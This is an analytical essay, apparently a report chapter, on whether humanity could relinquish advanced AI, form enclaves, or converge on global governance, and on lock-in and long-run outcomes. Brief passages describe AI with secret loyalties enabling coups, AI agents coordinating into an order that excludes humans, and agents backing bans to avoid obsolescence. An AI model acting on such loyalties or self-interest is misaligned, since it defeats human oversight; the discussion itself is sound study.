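Joy's best example was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without demanding anything in return. International treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Biological weapons would have taken enormous effort to create, but other countries or terrorists could then have copied them easily. AI models likewise cost far more to train than to copy.

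The 1972 treaty is less encouraging than Joy suggested. It had no provision for routine inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly running a huge biological weapons programme that lasted until around the end of the Cold War. The treaty probably made such weapons less respectable, but it did not stop a determined government from building them.

Nuclear weapons are a harder case because they gave their owners an obvious advantage. In June 1946 the United States submitted the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. The plan would have placed nuclear work under an international agency, but the UN never adopted it. Joy cites the historian Richard Rhodes, who blamed Bernard Baruch for insisting on sanctions but thought that Stalin would almost certainly have refused anyway. The Soviet Union exploded its own bomb in 1949.

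Tokugawa Japan only partly gave up the gun, though people often describe it as a country that did. Portuguese traders brought firearms in 1543, and within decades Japanese armies were using them by the thousand. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early 1600s, tightly controlled gunmaking. Many farmers kept guns to protect crops from animals, but the country was at peace and the weapons improved little for two centuries. The restraint lasted because one government controlled the supply, had few wars to fight and faced no serious invasion. It ended soon after American steam warships arrived in 1853. Japan could not drive them away and hurried to acquire modern weapons.

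Restraint over human cloning has been much easier to maintain. In 1997 scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and many countries then banned the use of cloning to produce a baby. Nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned one. But hardly anyone has much reason to try. Many cloned animals die before or soon after birth, most people who want children have better options, and allowing cloning would not make a country richer or help it win wars.

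Advanced AI is more like nuclear weapons than cloning, because anyone who kept developing it after others stopped could gain a great deal. In one respect it would be even harder to give up than nuclear weapons, because it also has civilian uses, such as keeping a company's accounts and designing medicines.

### A country on its own

A country that gave up AI while its neighbours kept it would need a defensive advantage, meaning that holding territory takes far fewer resources than conquering it. Assadi points out that the country could then give up AI without its rivals' agreement.

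A country without AI would need an enormous defensive advantage to stay safe from a country with it. Suppose the two start with equal output and spend the same share of it on their armed forces, and that an attacker must outspend the defender by 100 to one. If the economy with AI grows by 10 per cent a year and the one without it by 1 per cent, the country with AI can afford the conquest after about 54 years. If the required ratio were 10,000 to one, the country without AI would be safe for about 108 years.

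A fixed advantage therefore protects the weaker country only temporarily if the stronger country keeps growing faster. Lasting safety would require a barrier that no amount of spending could overcome, or weapons that could do more damage than any attacker would accept. A small nuclear arsenal may come close today, but it would stop deterring attacks if a more advanced country learned to destroy the missiles before launch or intercept them afterwards.

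Assadi's historical example is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. For a long time, the farmers who displaced foragers elsewhere could not reach the most remote islands, and some Andamanese still live by hunting and gathering. Any modern navy could land there, but Indian law keeps visitors away from North Sentinel Island, where the most isolated group lives. The group's independence, once protected by the sea, now depends on India's tolerance. The sea had also protected the Tasmanians, but the outsiders who eventually reached them did not tolerate their independence.

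Assadi notes that in tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from each other, which might create a barrier that nobody can cross. He leaves open whether technology will ultimately favour attackers or defenders. Even if it favours defenders, a country that gave up AI this century would first have to survive a very long period in which defenders might not have the advantage.

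A country that rejected advanced technology could also lose people even if it were never defeated in war, because those who wanted better medicine or higher incomes might emigrate. The government would have to accept this or ban emigration. It could encourage people to stay by leasing land or selling minerals to richer neighbours and sharing the income among its residents, but it would then depend on the economy it had rejected.

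### Slowing down in 2026

Many Americans want AI to develop more slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, Associated Press, 2026) describes a poll in which 64 per cent of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten thought the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control. Slightly less than half considered competing with China highly important, although President Donald Trump has opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage.

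These answers show that respondents wanted caution, not a life without AI. About half also thought it highly important for the government to promote technological innovation.

Some institutions have gone further by restricting AI internally. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, an Education Week article from September 2026, reports that New York City banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and that Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. These retreats are limited because students may still use AI at home and will look for work in an economy where it is widespread.

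AI companies have also begun to slow themselves down a little. In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement of AI models in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, while promising that progress would still seem fast. In November his company, Anthropic, delayed pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a vast amount of data, for its next model. According to the announcement, quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the delay would last at least six weeks, until January, and give the company time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Amodei called this delay very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

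The delay will probably have a tiny effect on AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development. The model's median estimate is that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so most of the work that leads to better models does not stop.

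Waiting periods would do more. They bar a company from using a new model to help develop its successors until a set time has passed. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei suggests that the law require 60 to 90 days. According to Lifland, the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months.

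The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay. Lifland recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would want the United States to resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group wants to use that time to prepare the world for superintelligence, which it does not think people can prevent forever. So even some of the strongest advocates of slowing down propose something quite different from Joy's relinquishment.

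### Communities that live apart

The Amish, a Christian group in North America, show that a community can reject modern technology for generations while its neighbours adopt it. They travel by horse and buggy and forbid their members to own cars. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates the Amish population at 421,200 in June 2026, 32 per cent more than in 2017. In the previous year they founded 43 settlements, and no existing settlement dissolved.

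The Amish population doubles about every 20 years. Holmes, in *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000*, puts it at 5,000 in 1900, which fits that rate well. *How Do I Count Thee?* finds that most other measures of growth, such as counts of households and church districts, have similar doubling times. The population grew by only 2.5 per cent in the latest year, a rate that would double it in about 28 years, but one year's estimate does not establish a slowdown.

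The growth comes almost entirely from large families. Amish couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85 per cent of those children join the church as young adults. If every child grew up and married, each generation would be

5 × 0.85 / 2 ≈ 2.1

times as large as the one before. The community would keep growing as long as more than 40 per cent of the children stayed. It can therefore afford to let people leave, and *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* includes an account that stresses the lack of outside barriers for those who want to join modern society.

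The Amish meet the assumptions in the table with a great deal of outside help. They are pacifists, and the US government defends them. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The Amish start new settlements partly to find fertile farmland at reasonable prices. If AI agents bid up the price of land, families that already owned farms would become richer, but their children would find it harder to buy farms of their own.

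### Could they outlast everyone else?

Robin Hanson argues in *The Insular Fertile Future* that groups like the Amish might eventually replace the mainstream. Birth rates have fallen as societies have grown richer, and he blames a global elite culture that celebrates careers more than parenthood. If the world's population halved every two generations, humanity would die out in about 1,600 years. Before then, selection would favour groups that still had many children. The likely winners would also be insular enough to keep those children from leaving for the dominant culture.

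In a later post, *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, Hanson made this his default expectation. He expects an economic decline and a pause in innovation to begin in about 40 years and last for several centuries. Insular, fertile groups would then repopulate the world. The pause would help groups that reject new technology, because they lose little when none is being developed. He compares their rise to that of fertile Christians in a declining Rome, which they came to dominate.

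If the Amish kept doubling every 20 years, they would number 340 million, about the current US population, in a little over 190 years. But a way of life built on small rural communities may not work for hundreds of millions of people. The land would run out, and those who moved to cities would have much more contact with the mainstream. *I don't think the Amish are the future of America* attributes high fertility in such groups to keeping women at home and poorly educated. If that is right, more choices for Amish women could slow growth. Hanson himself says in *Bow To Our Future Overlords* that only a few groups have become insular enough in the last few centuries.

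AI is a larger weakness in Hanson's argument, which depends on innovation stalling because there are fewer people. AI systems could do the research instead. AI agents could also multiply much faster than any human family. A group that doubled every 20 years would be 32 times larger after a century, while software that doubled every year would grow that much in five years. The Amish might outbreed other humans and still make up a tiny share of the economy. Hanson acknowledged that much could change before his prediction came true, and he gave his own book about brain emulations as an example.

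Fertility would matter more in politics if only humans could vote, because an insular group could become a majority without owning much. The rest of society might stop tolerating the group before then. Hanson thinks the dominant culture may try to repress such groups, and warns that this would increase the risk of human extinction. He would prefer new subcultures that kept most mainstream values but experimented with marriage and parenting, though he doubts the mainstream would tolerate this.

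### Enclaves that use AI to keep the world out

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris describes a future in which communities use AI to shut out the modern world. He assumes that neither AI nor a small group of people seizes power, that everyone receives enough income to live on, and that governments do not decide which beliefs AI may help people protect. He makes these generous assumptions to show what could still go wrong.

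In his scenario, people have good reasons to withdraw. AI produces entertainment that is extremely good at holding attention, and new social movements spread faster than anyone can judge them. Manipulation also becomes cheap. Suppose a swindler needs $10,000 worth of expert work to study each target and succeeds one time in ten. The swindle is profitable only if victims can lose more than $100,000. If AI does the same work for $10, anyone with more than $100 to lose becomes a profitable target.

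Withdrawal also becomes much easier. Today, parents who want to protect their children from mainstream culture have to check books and websites, find other teachers and live near like-minded families. An AI could write thousands of enjoyable novels that fit the family's beliefs, teach advanced mathematics without mentioning evolution, and read every message the children receive. Children raised in isolation often struggle to find good jobs today, but that would not matter if nobody needed to work. If medicine also ended ageing, the elders who set the rules in 2025 could still be in charge a thousand years later.

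A community isolated enough to keep nearly all its children could last without large families. Couples need an average of about 2.4 children to keep the population steady if 15 per cent of the children leave, but just over 2 if only 1 per cent leave. Near-perfect isolation could therefore preserve many groups that are too small or have too few children to survive now.

An enclave that used AI to filter out outside ideas would still depend on the technology it was trying to escape. Amish families can maintain a buggy themselves, whereas a family behind an AI filter would have to trust whoever trains, updates and powers it. A change in a company's policy could expose the whole community to outside ideas overnight. The community could run its own system, but it would still need computer chips and a defence against newer AI systems that tried to get past the filter.

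Shlegeris doubts that careful reflection would break up such enclaves, because most people do not put it first. When a belief is central to who they are, they will keep it and reject the method that threatens it. A devout Christian whose AI says that Christianity is unfounded, for example, will probably switch to a competing AI. Others expect that members who considered all the evidence carefully would want their beliefs to follow it, and that those who think the Earth is a few thousand years old would give up the idea. Shlegeris thinks his friends expect this because they value truth-seeking unusually highly and assume that everybody else does too.

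His answer is plausible for adults who choose an enclave, but it doesn't cover children who have never had the choice. They might change their minds if they met an honest AI that cared about their welfare, and it would be hard to prevent every such meeting for a lifetime. But parents have good reason to block unfamiliar AI systems, because many would be trying to exploit their children, and blocking those systems can also block the honest ones.

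Governments could ban filters that hide the truth, or AI companies could refuse to supply them. Shlegeris thinks a ban is possible but illiberal, and notes that the United States already lets parents teach their children at home. A narrower rule could let adults filter what they see while guaranteeing every child some contact with outsiders. Many communities would see even this rule as an attack on their way of life.

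Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, imagines a whole world of sealed societies, where AI screens everything that crosses a border and rulers might even design new members who never want to leave. A strong defensive advantage would protect cruel societies as well as kind ones. Mountains and oceans once let local customs persist for centuries, and outsiders ended some terrible ones, as when the British banned the burning of widows in India. Even if every society were pleasant, people born into one that didn't suit them could not move. A real right to leave would require an outsider strong enough to enforce it, and no enclave could be completely safe from that outsider.

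## Would the world converge on common governance?

A single world authority could end uncontrolled competition and enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI. No such authority has ever existed, and neither history nor theory shows that one has to emerge. Advanced AI could make one more likely by giving a single country overwhelming power or by helping rivals make agreements they can verify. AI could also make a bad world order much harder to escape.

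### Singletons and world governments

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and controls the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A world government is one kind of singleton. A superintelligent machine that nobody could resist would be another. A civilisation whose members all came to hold the same basic values would also count, because they would act as one without anyone giving orders. But a government that ruled all of Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

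A singleton need not control everyday life. Bostrom imagines a machine that enforces a few background rules, for instance to guarantee security, and that the inhabitants hardly notice. They could otherwise pursue different goals, as citizens of a liberal democracy do. All singletons share the ability to solve problems that a world of independent powers cannot, such as arms races and Hanson's race to colonise space.

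Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. This prediction is weaker than it seems, because it has no deadline and covers everything from a world dictatorship to universal agreement about morality. Assadi considers only the narrower possibility of a world government that holds a monopoly on legitimate force over all of civilisation, including any part of it in space.

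### From 600,000 communities to 200

Bostrom's historical evidence is that people have organised themselves into ever larger units, from bands of foragers to city-states, nations and regional alliances. In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt cited an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC. It now has about 200.

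If the number of states kept falling at the same average rate, it would take roughly another 2,000 years to reach one. But it has not fallen steadily, and it rose in the twentieth century as colonies became independent. Assadi also points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world, just as no organism has ever absorbed all other life. The last mergers may be the hardest, because small states have often united against a common enemy and the last two powers would not have one. The trend is therefore better evidence for a few large blocs than for a single state.

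Besides the trend, Wendt's argument rests on the claim that people want recognition as well as safety, meaning that they want others to accept them as having rights and a legitimate standing. People without it, such as slaves, will struggle for it when they can. Holding them down takes a lot of resources, and rulers place little value on deference from people they despise, so unequal orders tend to break down. At the same time, rivalry between states makes weapons ever more destructive, which gives states a growing reason to pool their security. Wendt describes five stages: a system of states, a society of states, a world society, collective security and finally a world state.

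This world state could be quite loose. Countries could keep their own cultures, economies and even armies, as long as they accepted binding common decisions about the use of force. Wendt thinks a completed European Union would qualify if it covered the whole world. In a January 2003 draft of the article, he guessed that a world state would emerge within 100 years, though his argument did not depend on the date. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) gives his guess as about 200 years.

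Wendt accepts that the fear of destruction would not be enough to produce a world state. Nuclear-armed states can deter each other, and during the Cold War they preferred a tense stand-off to giving up their sovereignty. He therefore also relies on the desire for recognition, but that desire has often broken up larger political units. The colonies that demanded recognition in the twentieth century mostly wanted states of their own rather than an equal place in an empire.

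Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that Wendt neglects human choice while relying on it. If governments have to choose each step, they could stop at collective security and stay there. Wendt has identified a pressure towards world government but has not shown that it is irresistible.

Robin Hanson has suggested a less formal path, summarised by Assadi, in which national elites may merge into one global elite whose members coordinate policy so closely that they become a kind of world government. As an example of convergence, Assadi notes that very different countries have similar rules on human cloning. But a country gives up almost nothing by banning cloning. Donald Trump has objected that slowing AI would give China an advantage, which suggests that elites still think as rivals when the stakes are high.

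### Transfer, growth and conquest

Governments could voluntarily hand over power, probably to existing international organisations, most of which cannot use force. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds help from those it finds trying to build nuclear weapons, but North Korea still built them. By Assadi's test, such organisations would become a world government if they could directly enforce their decisions.

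Jebari and Adler describe how trade might lead to common governance. Trading countries need common standards and ways to settle disputes, and they lose more if they go to war with each other. In the 1950s France, West Germany and four neighbours pooled their coal and steel, the materials they would have needed to fight each other, and the European Union grew out of that arrangement. World trade rose from about 25 per cent of world output in 1972 to 63 per cent in 2022. The political scientist John Mearsheimer, however, argues that powerful states use international institutions as tools, so states that value their independence will not submit to them. The European Union is a partial counterexample, though the United States protected most member states while they integrated.

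A shock might speed up convergence. Bostrom notes that both the League of Nations and the United Nations followed world wars. A new ideology could also speed it up. Assadi observes that someone in the year 600 who wondered which state might unite the Middle East and North Africa would have thought of Persia and Byzantium and missed the rise of Islam.

The alternative is conquest. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent and took it from the margins of politics to a leading position. Assadi suggests that another acceleration might take a country from 15 per cent, roughly the share he gives for the United States or China, to 95 per cent. How long that would take depends on how much faster the country grew than the rest of the world.

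| Annual growth of the leading country | Annual growth of everyone else | Time to go from 15% to 95% of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3% | about 480 years |
| 2% | 0% | about 240 years |
| 30% | 3% | about 20 years |

Even 20 years is a long time to keep such a lead. If a rival matched the faster growth rate after one year, the leader would have gained only 26 per cent on it. Amodei's estimate that the best American models are at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones therefore counts against this route, unless growth becomes far faster than 30 per cent. Britain's case also gives little reason to expect conquest to succeed, since it built a vast empire but could not impose its will on other major powers far from Europe.

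Wealth also does little to help a country conquer a weaker one that has nuclear weapons. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but much more than a twentieth of its influence. Conversely, a new weapon could allow conquest without any great change in wealth. Assadi gives the example of a country that alone learns to block nuclear missiles.

In a 2026 discussion published by Forethought, a research organisation, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson considered why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country could use that lead and its planned space-based interceptors to shut rivals out of space. Interceptors that stopped 99 per cent of 1,000 warheads would still let ten through. To have an even chance of stopping them all, the system would need about a 99.93 per cent chance of stopping each one. Rivals would also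 see the system being built and could try to jam it or attack before it was ready.

### Two obstacles to agreement

Rivals can restrain each other without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. They policed the system themselves. Assadi also cites the worldwide campaign to limit ozone-damaging chemicals. But the fishers could easily see a neighbour in the wrong spot, and industry could replace the chemicals at a tolerable cost, whereas AI research is harder to observe and far more tempting to pursue.

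Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why even rational rivals sometimes fail to agree. War destroys things, so both sides would do better to settle on the likely result and skip the fighting. In his example, two states are dividing $100. Each can instead go to war at a cost of $20, with an even chance of winning everything. War is then worth

0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30

to each side, and both prefer any division that gives them more than that, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. More generally, if state A would win with probability p, and war would cost A and B the shares a and b of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A gets between p − a and p + b.

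Private information can hide this range. If both states are certain they would win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy them both. Rational leaders with the same facts would not disagree like this, but each side knows things about its own forces and determination that the other does not. Neither can credibly tell the other, because weak states gain by pretending to be strong. A strong state could reveal its best weapon to prove its strength, but doing so may make the weapon less effective.

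The other obstacle is that states cannot bind themselves to keep an agreement. Assadi gives the case of two countries that agree the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could divide the territory 60 to 40 to match those odds, but the extra territory may make the first country stronger. With Fearon's costs of war, the second country can expect $20 from fighting now. If the deal raised its opponent's chance of victory to 80 per cent, it could expect nothing from fighting later and might have to accept almost any new demand. It may therefore fight now, even though both countries would prefer a 60 to 40 division that lasted.

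Fearon considers a third explanation for war, that some prizes, such as a throne, cannot be divided. He finds it less convincing because rivals can usually pay compensation or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that these cases are also commitment problems, because the loser of a lottery, for example, can still go to war.

### What AI would change

AI advisers could help leaders avoid plain mistakes by forecasting the consequences of their decisions. Assadi suggests that the First World War might not have happened if the leaders of Germany, Austria and Russia had understood that they were starting a total war. AI advisers could also handle negotiations too complex for people.

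AI could also help states prove claims that depend on private information. The United States cannot easily prove that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike without showing an enemy how to destroy them. Cryptographic methods called zero-knowledge proofs can establish that a claim is true without revealing anything else, and might one day help with such problems. Reliable lie detectors would let leaders show that they meant what they said. But AI also creates new secrets, such as the abilities of an unreleased model, which a satellite cannot photograph as it can a missile silo. AI could also make deception more convincing.

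Commitment may be the more dangerous problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to a race for superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state wins the race. With the numbers from Fearon's example, a rival could expect $30 from a war today. Once the leader had superintelligence, the rival would expect to lose any war. The rival would have reason to stay peaceful now only if it trusted the leader to give it at least $30 later, but such a promise would be hard to enforce once the leader had superintelligence.

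Requiring a deposit might help deter countries from breaking an agreement. Some scholars have proposed that countries joining an environmental treaty should pay a large sum to a third party and lose it if they cheat. If a country deposited $500 billion and inspectors had a 40 per cent chance of catching a violation, cheating would cost it $200 billion on average. That may be enough to protect a fishery or a climate target. It is unlikely to deter a government that expects superintelligence to be worth trillions, or to make the government too powerful for the deposit holder to penalise.

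A 2015 programming contest offers some evidence that the jointly built "treaty bots" mentioned earlier could be sabotaged. The contest asked entrants to write software for checking that objects presented for disarmament were nuclear warheads. The code had to look harmless to experts but secretly let a country pass off fakes. The winning program could accept an object containing very little nuclear material. Stricter programming languages might have blocked that trick, but two countries could still misunderstand or dispute what their shared software was supposed to do.

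Goldstein and Salib expect AI to make it cheaper to monitor agreements, detect fraud and make credible commitments. That seems right for ordinary contracts, where courts can enforce the terms that software monitors. For agreements between great powers, the effect depends on whether verification improves faster than concealment, and nobody has good grounds for confidence either way.

### Would people come to want the same things?

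Agreement would be easier if people wanted the same things, but greater wealth could help even if their values stayed different. People usually care less about each extra dollar as they get richer, so they have less reason to risk their lives for more. Suppose each doubling of wealth above subsistence adds one point of wellbeing, and death counts as zero. Someone at twice the subsistence level has one point and would have two after another doubling, so a gamble that doubles their wealth is worth taking at any risk of death below 50 per cent. Someone at 1,024 times the subsistence level has ten points and could gain only an eleventh, so they should refuse the same gamble if the risk is above about 9 per cent.

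Moral and political views might also converge. Assadi distinguishes three reasons:

- Many disputes may really be about facts. A socialist and a conservative who both want to reduce poverty might agree once they had better evidence about what works.
- If there are moral facts that careful inquiry can discover, people might converge on them as they do in physics.
- Even without such facts, people who thought carefully about their own values might all arrive in roughly the same place.

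Agreement about facts is the strongest of the three reasons to expect convergence, but governments that agree about how superintelligence works can still disagree about who should control it. The other two reasons depend on unresolved questions in philosophy and on people wanting to know the answers. The philosopher William MacAskill worries that people will avoid moral truths that conflict with what they already want. Shlegeris's point about believers who switch to a more agreeable AI is similar.

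Goldstein and Salib answer that isolation makes a belief harder to spread. A visionary who retreats to the desert to protect a belief may die there without followers, while one who preaches to everybody risks being persuaded in return. If open argument favours true ideas over catchy ones, beliefs should improve over time. Cheap AI filters weaken this answer, because a community could use them to protect its beliefs without physically withdrawing. AI could also produce a worse kind of agreement if billions of people relied on a few models and slowly adopted the opinions in the models' output.

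### International agreements and a worldwide ban

Existing agreements on AI fall far short of a common authority. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm but accepted no binding limits. The Council of Europe opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but excludes national defence. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. That August the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments, neither of which can compel anyone.

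The European Union's AI Act comes closer to common government, since it binds all 27 member states and foreign companies that sell there. It works because the members had already built courts and a common market. None of these measures stops a government from developing any AI it wants for military use. In December 2026, Lifland and the AI Futures Project were still proposing that the United States and China negotiate an international slowdown.

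A worldwide ban on advanced AI would need much more. Inspectors could begin with the few factories that make the most advanced chips, track where the chips go and visit large data centres. Enforcement would get harder if research continued to make AI software more efficient. If the computing power needed to build a forbidden system halved every year, a project that needed 100,000 chips today would need about 100 in ten years. An effective ban might therefore have to restrict research and publication as well as hardware.

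Someone would also have to punish violations of the ban. A coalition of great powers could cut a small country off from chips, trade and finance, but it could hardly use force against a nuclear-armed member. Among the strongest states, a ban would depend on each believing that the others were complying and that a race would be worse. A world government would not need to rely on that belief, but countries that do not trust each other to keep a ban are unlikely to agree to share a government.

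### Could a common order last forever?

Political orders have always decayed, partly because rulers die and their successors want something else. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could end this, because AI systems need not die or change their goals. An institution that gave them its aims and the power to enforce them might pursue those aims almost indefinitely.

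Small changes in an order's reliability can greatly change how long it is likely to last. An order with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year has an even chance of lasting 69 years. If AI cut that risk to one in a million, the figure would be about 690,000 years. Bostrom likewise suggests that surveillance and mind control might let a singleton prevent every internal challenge and remain stable forever.

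Goldstein and Salib reply that the argument assumes its hardest part, a "dominant institution" whose military and economic superiority nobody contests. No institution in history has had such superiority. They see no obvious way for one to arise if advanced AI emerges in liberal democracies, where elections, separate branches of government and individual rights exist to prevent such dominance. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the major powers might create one together, with AI guaranteeing that each power gets part of what it wants. Goldstein and Salib doubt that anyone would choose such a permanent bargain when contracts, laws and elections offer weaker ones.

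They are right that technical durability is not enough, but they overlook a reason from Fearon's theory for wanting an AI-backed treaty. Contracts and laws bind people because a state enforces them. Two great powers have no state above them and can put little trust in each other's ordinary commitments, so they might want an AI to enforce a treaty. The treaty need not be permanent. One that expired after 30 years unless both sides renewed it would solve much of the same problem, provided that the AI actually gave up its enforcement powers when the treaty expired.

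A dominant institution could also arise without a bargain. A military breakthrough might produce one, and *Here Are The Pathways* describes how AI could help a small group take over a government, through much better surveillance or systems with secret loyalties. A coup in one country would not by itself create a world order, but if it happened in the country with a decisive lead in AI, the democratic safeguards that Goldstein and Salib rely on would already be gone.

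### AI agents as parties to the order

International law mostly deals with states, which have territory and populations. AI agents with their own property would fit badly into this system. A single agent might run copies in ten countries and own companies in all of them. It would gain from common laws and uninterrupted trade, which could make AI agents a stronger force for global integration than Hanson's human elite. But it could equally move its business to whichever country had the weakest rules, leaving governments competing to attract it.

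AI agents' promises might be more reliable than those of states. An agent could let others inspect its records or pledge its own wealth as a deposit. But punishing an agent is less effective if its copies carry on elsewhere, so a treaty would have to say which copies it bound. Some writers expect very intelligent agents to coordinate so well that they would act as one, but Assadi doubts this for the reasons given earlier.

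AI agents could also form a common order without founding any institution. Bostrom describes a moral code whose followers give preferential treatment to others who follow it. Suppose that obeying the code costs an agent 3 per cent of its income, and that preferential treatment adds up to 10 per cent, in proportion to the share of its trading partners who follow the code. Joining then raises the agent's income once more than 30 per cent of its partners have joined, and after that the code could spread to everyone. Bostrom would call the result a singleton if the code coordinated behaviour closely enough. This could happen without anyone voting for it, and the code might not count humans as members. People who could not follow its rules, or who had little to trade, might be excluded.

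The pacifying effect of wealth may not apply to AI agents either. An agent that valued its thousandth data centre as much as its first would be just as willing to gamble when rich as when poor. Nobody knows whether AI agents would want recognition in Wendt's sense, but if they did, an order that denied them any standing would have to control them by force, which would become harder as they took over more of the work.

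AI agents that expected better models to make them obsolete might support a ban on building those models. They could be useful inspectors, since they would understand the technology and stand to lose from its progress. People would then depend on existing AI agents to protect them from newer ones.

### Common governance and extinction

Jebari and Adler, writing for the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, argue that common governance would make human extinction much less likely. They mean any "world system of governance" that settles disputes with recognised authority, makes war between states much rarer and helps countries cooperate. It could be a world state or a close union of independent states.

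In their view, it would reduce the danger in several ways. Great powers would be less likely to fight with nuclear or biological weapons. They would also have less reason to rush dangerous technology, as the Soviet Union did with a bioweapons programme that could produce up to 90 tons of smallpox and accidentally released anthrax in 1979. Finally, countries could cooperate on projects that require trust. The astronomer Carl Sagan warned that without such trust, a system for deflecting asteroids might increase the risk of extinction.

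The philosopher David Thorstad doubted that unity would help so much. He argued that the US government already has reason to protect about 4 per cent of humanity, so a government responsible for everyone would have only about 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction. Jebari and Adler answer that the benefit would come from ending rivalry between states, not from leaders caring about more people. This is a good answer for nuclear war and arms races, but it is less complete for AI, because a world government could still build a system that it failed to control, and no independent power would be left to stop it.

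When a world system arrives matters as much as how large its benefit is. Jebari and Adler cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If that risk stayed the same every century, the chance of disaster within 1,000 years would be 84 per cent. A world system that immediately cut the risk to one in 60 per century would reduce that chance to about 15 per cent. But if the system took 500 years to arrive, the chance of disaster before then would be 60 per cent.

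Jebari and Adler think a world system is likely within a few centuries if it is likely at all, and point to the growth of trade and international institutions over the past 50 years. Fifty years is a short period from which to predict several centuries. Their argument also depends on the system lasting, and the theorists they cite for its stability, including Wendt and Francis Fukuyama, mostly assumed that its members would be human.

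## How good or bad would each future be in the long run?

The ranking of the four futures depends on whose lives matter and on what makes a life go well. Unsteered competition could be the best if vast numbers of AI agents have lives worth living, and the worst if the agents feel nothing. Shared property law and a global government that people can correct both do fairly well on most moral views. A worldwide retreat would keep human life familiar but probably could not last. Some philosophers argue that even a rich, free and happy civilisation could miss most of the value within its reach.

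### Four types of trajectory

*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) sorts the paths civilisation could take into four types. In a status quo trajectory, life stays broadly recognisable. In a catastrophe trajectory, one or more disasters do civilisation great harm. In a technological transformation trajectory, technology puts civilisation on a fundamentally different course. In an astronomical trajectory, civilisation expands beyond Earth. One type can lead to another, since new technology could cause a catastrophe or make space settlement possible.

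Baum and colleagues call any civilisation that descends from today's people "human", even if robots run it. If AI agents replaced everyone and kept civilisation going, human civilisation in this sense would survive. It might grow enormously, and its trajectory could rise steeply even while the last people were dying.

Only a worldwide retreat is meant to keep civilisation on a status quo trajectory, and Baum and colleagues doubt that any such trajectory can last. It would end at the latest when the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, in a few hundred million to a few billion years. A civilisation that had settled other stars could continue until they stop shining in about 10¹⁴ years, which is 100,000 times as long as a billion years on Earth.

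Our galaxy alone may have billions of planets that people could settle, but growth would still slow down. Once civilisation makes the fullest possible use of every region it holds, it can grow only by spreading outwards. If it spreads at a constant speed, it fills a sphere whose volume increases with the cube of time. Its growth rate would be about 0.3 per cent a year after 1,000 years and 0.0003 per cent after a million years.

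A larger civilisation can also contain more misery. Baum and colleagues describe trajectories in which the average life is worse than no experience at all, for example because a few rulers enslave everyone else. Each newly settled planet would then lower total welfare.

### The futures side by side

The table assumes that all humanity retreats, because a single country or community could not decide the fate of everyone else.

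| | Shared property law | Unsteered competition | Worldwide retreat | Global governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of trajectory | Transformation, then astronomical | Transformation, then astronomical, with a possible catastrophe for humans | Status quo | Any of the four |
| Survival | Humans survive if AI agents respect their property | Civilisation probably survives, but humans may not | Safe from AI while the ban holds, but exposed to natural disasters | Less danger from war, but one failure could affect everybody |
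| Who exists | Billions of humans and many more AI agents | Vast numbers of AI agents, perhaps no humans | Humans only | As many of each as the authority allows |
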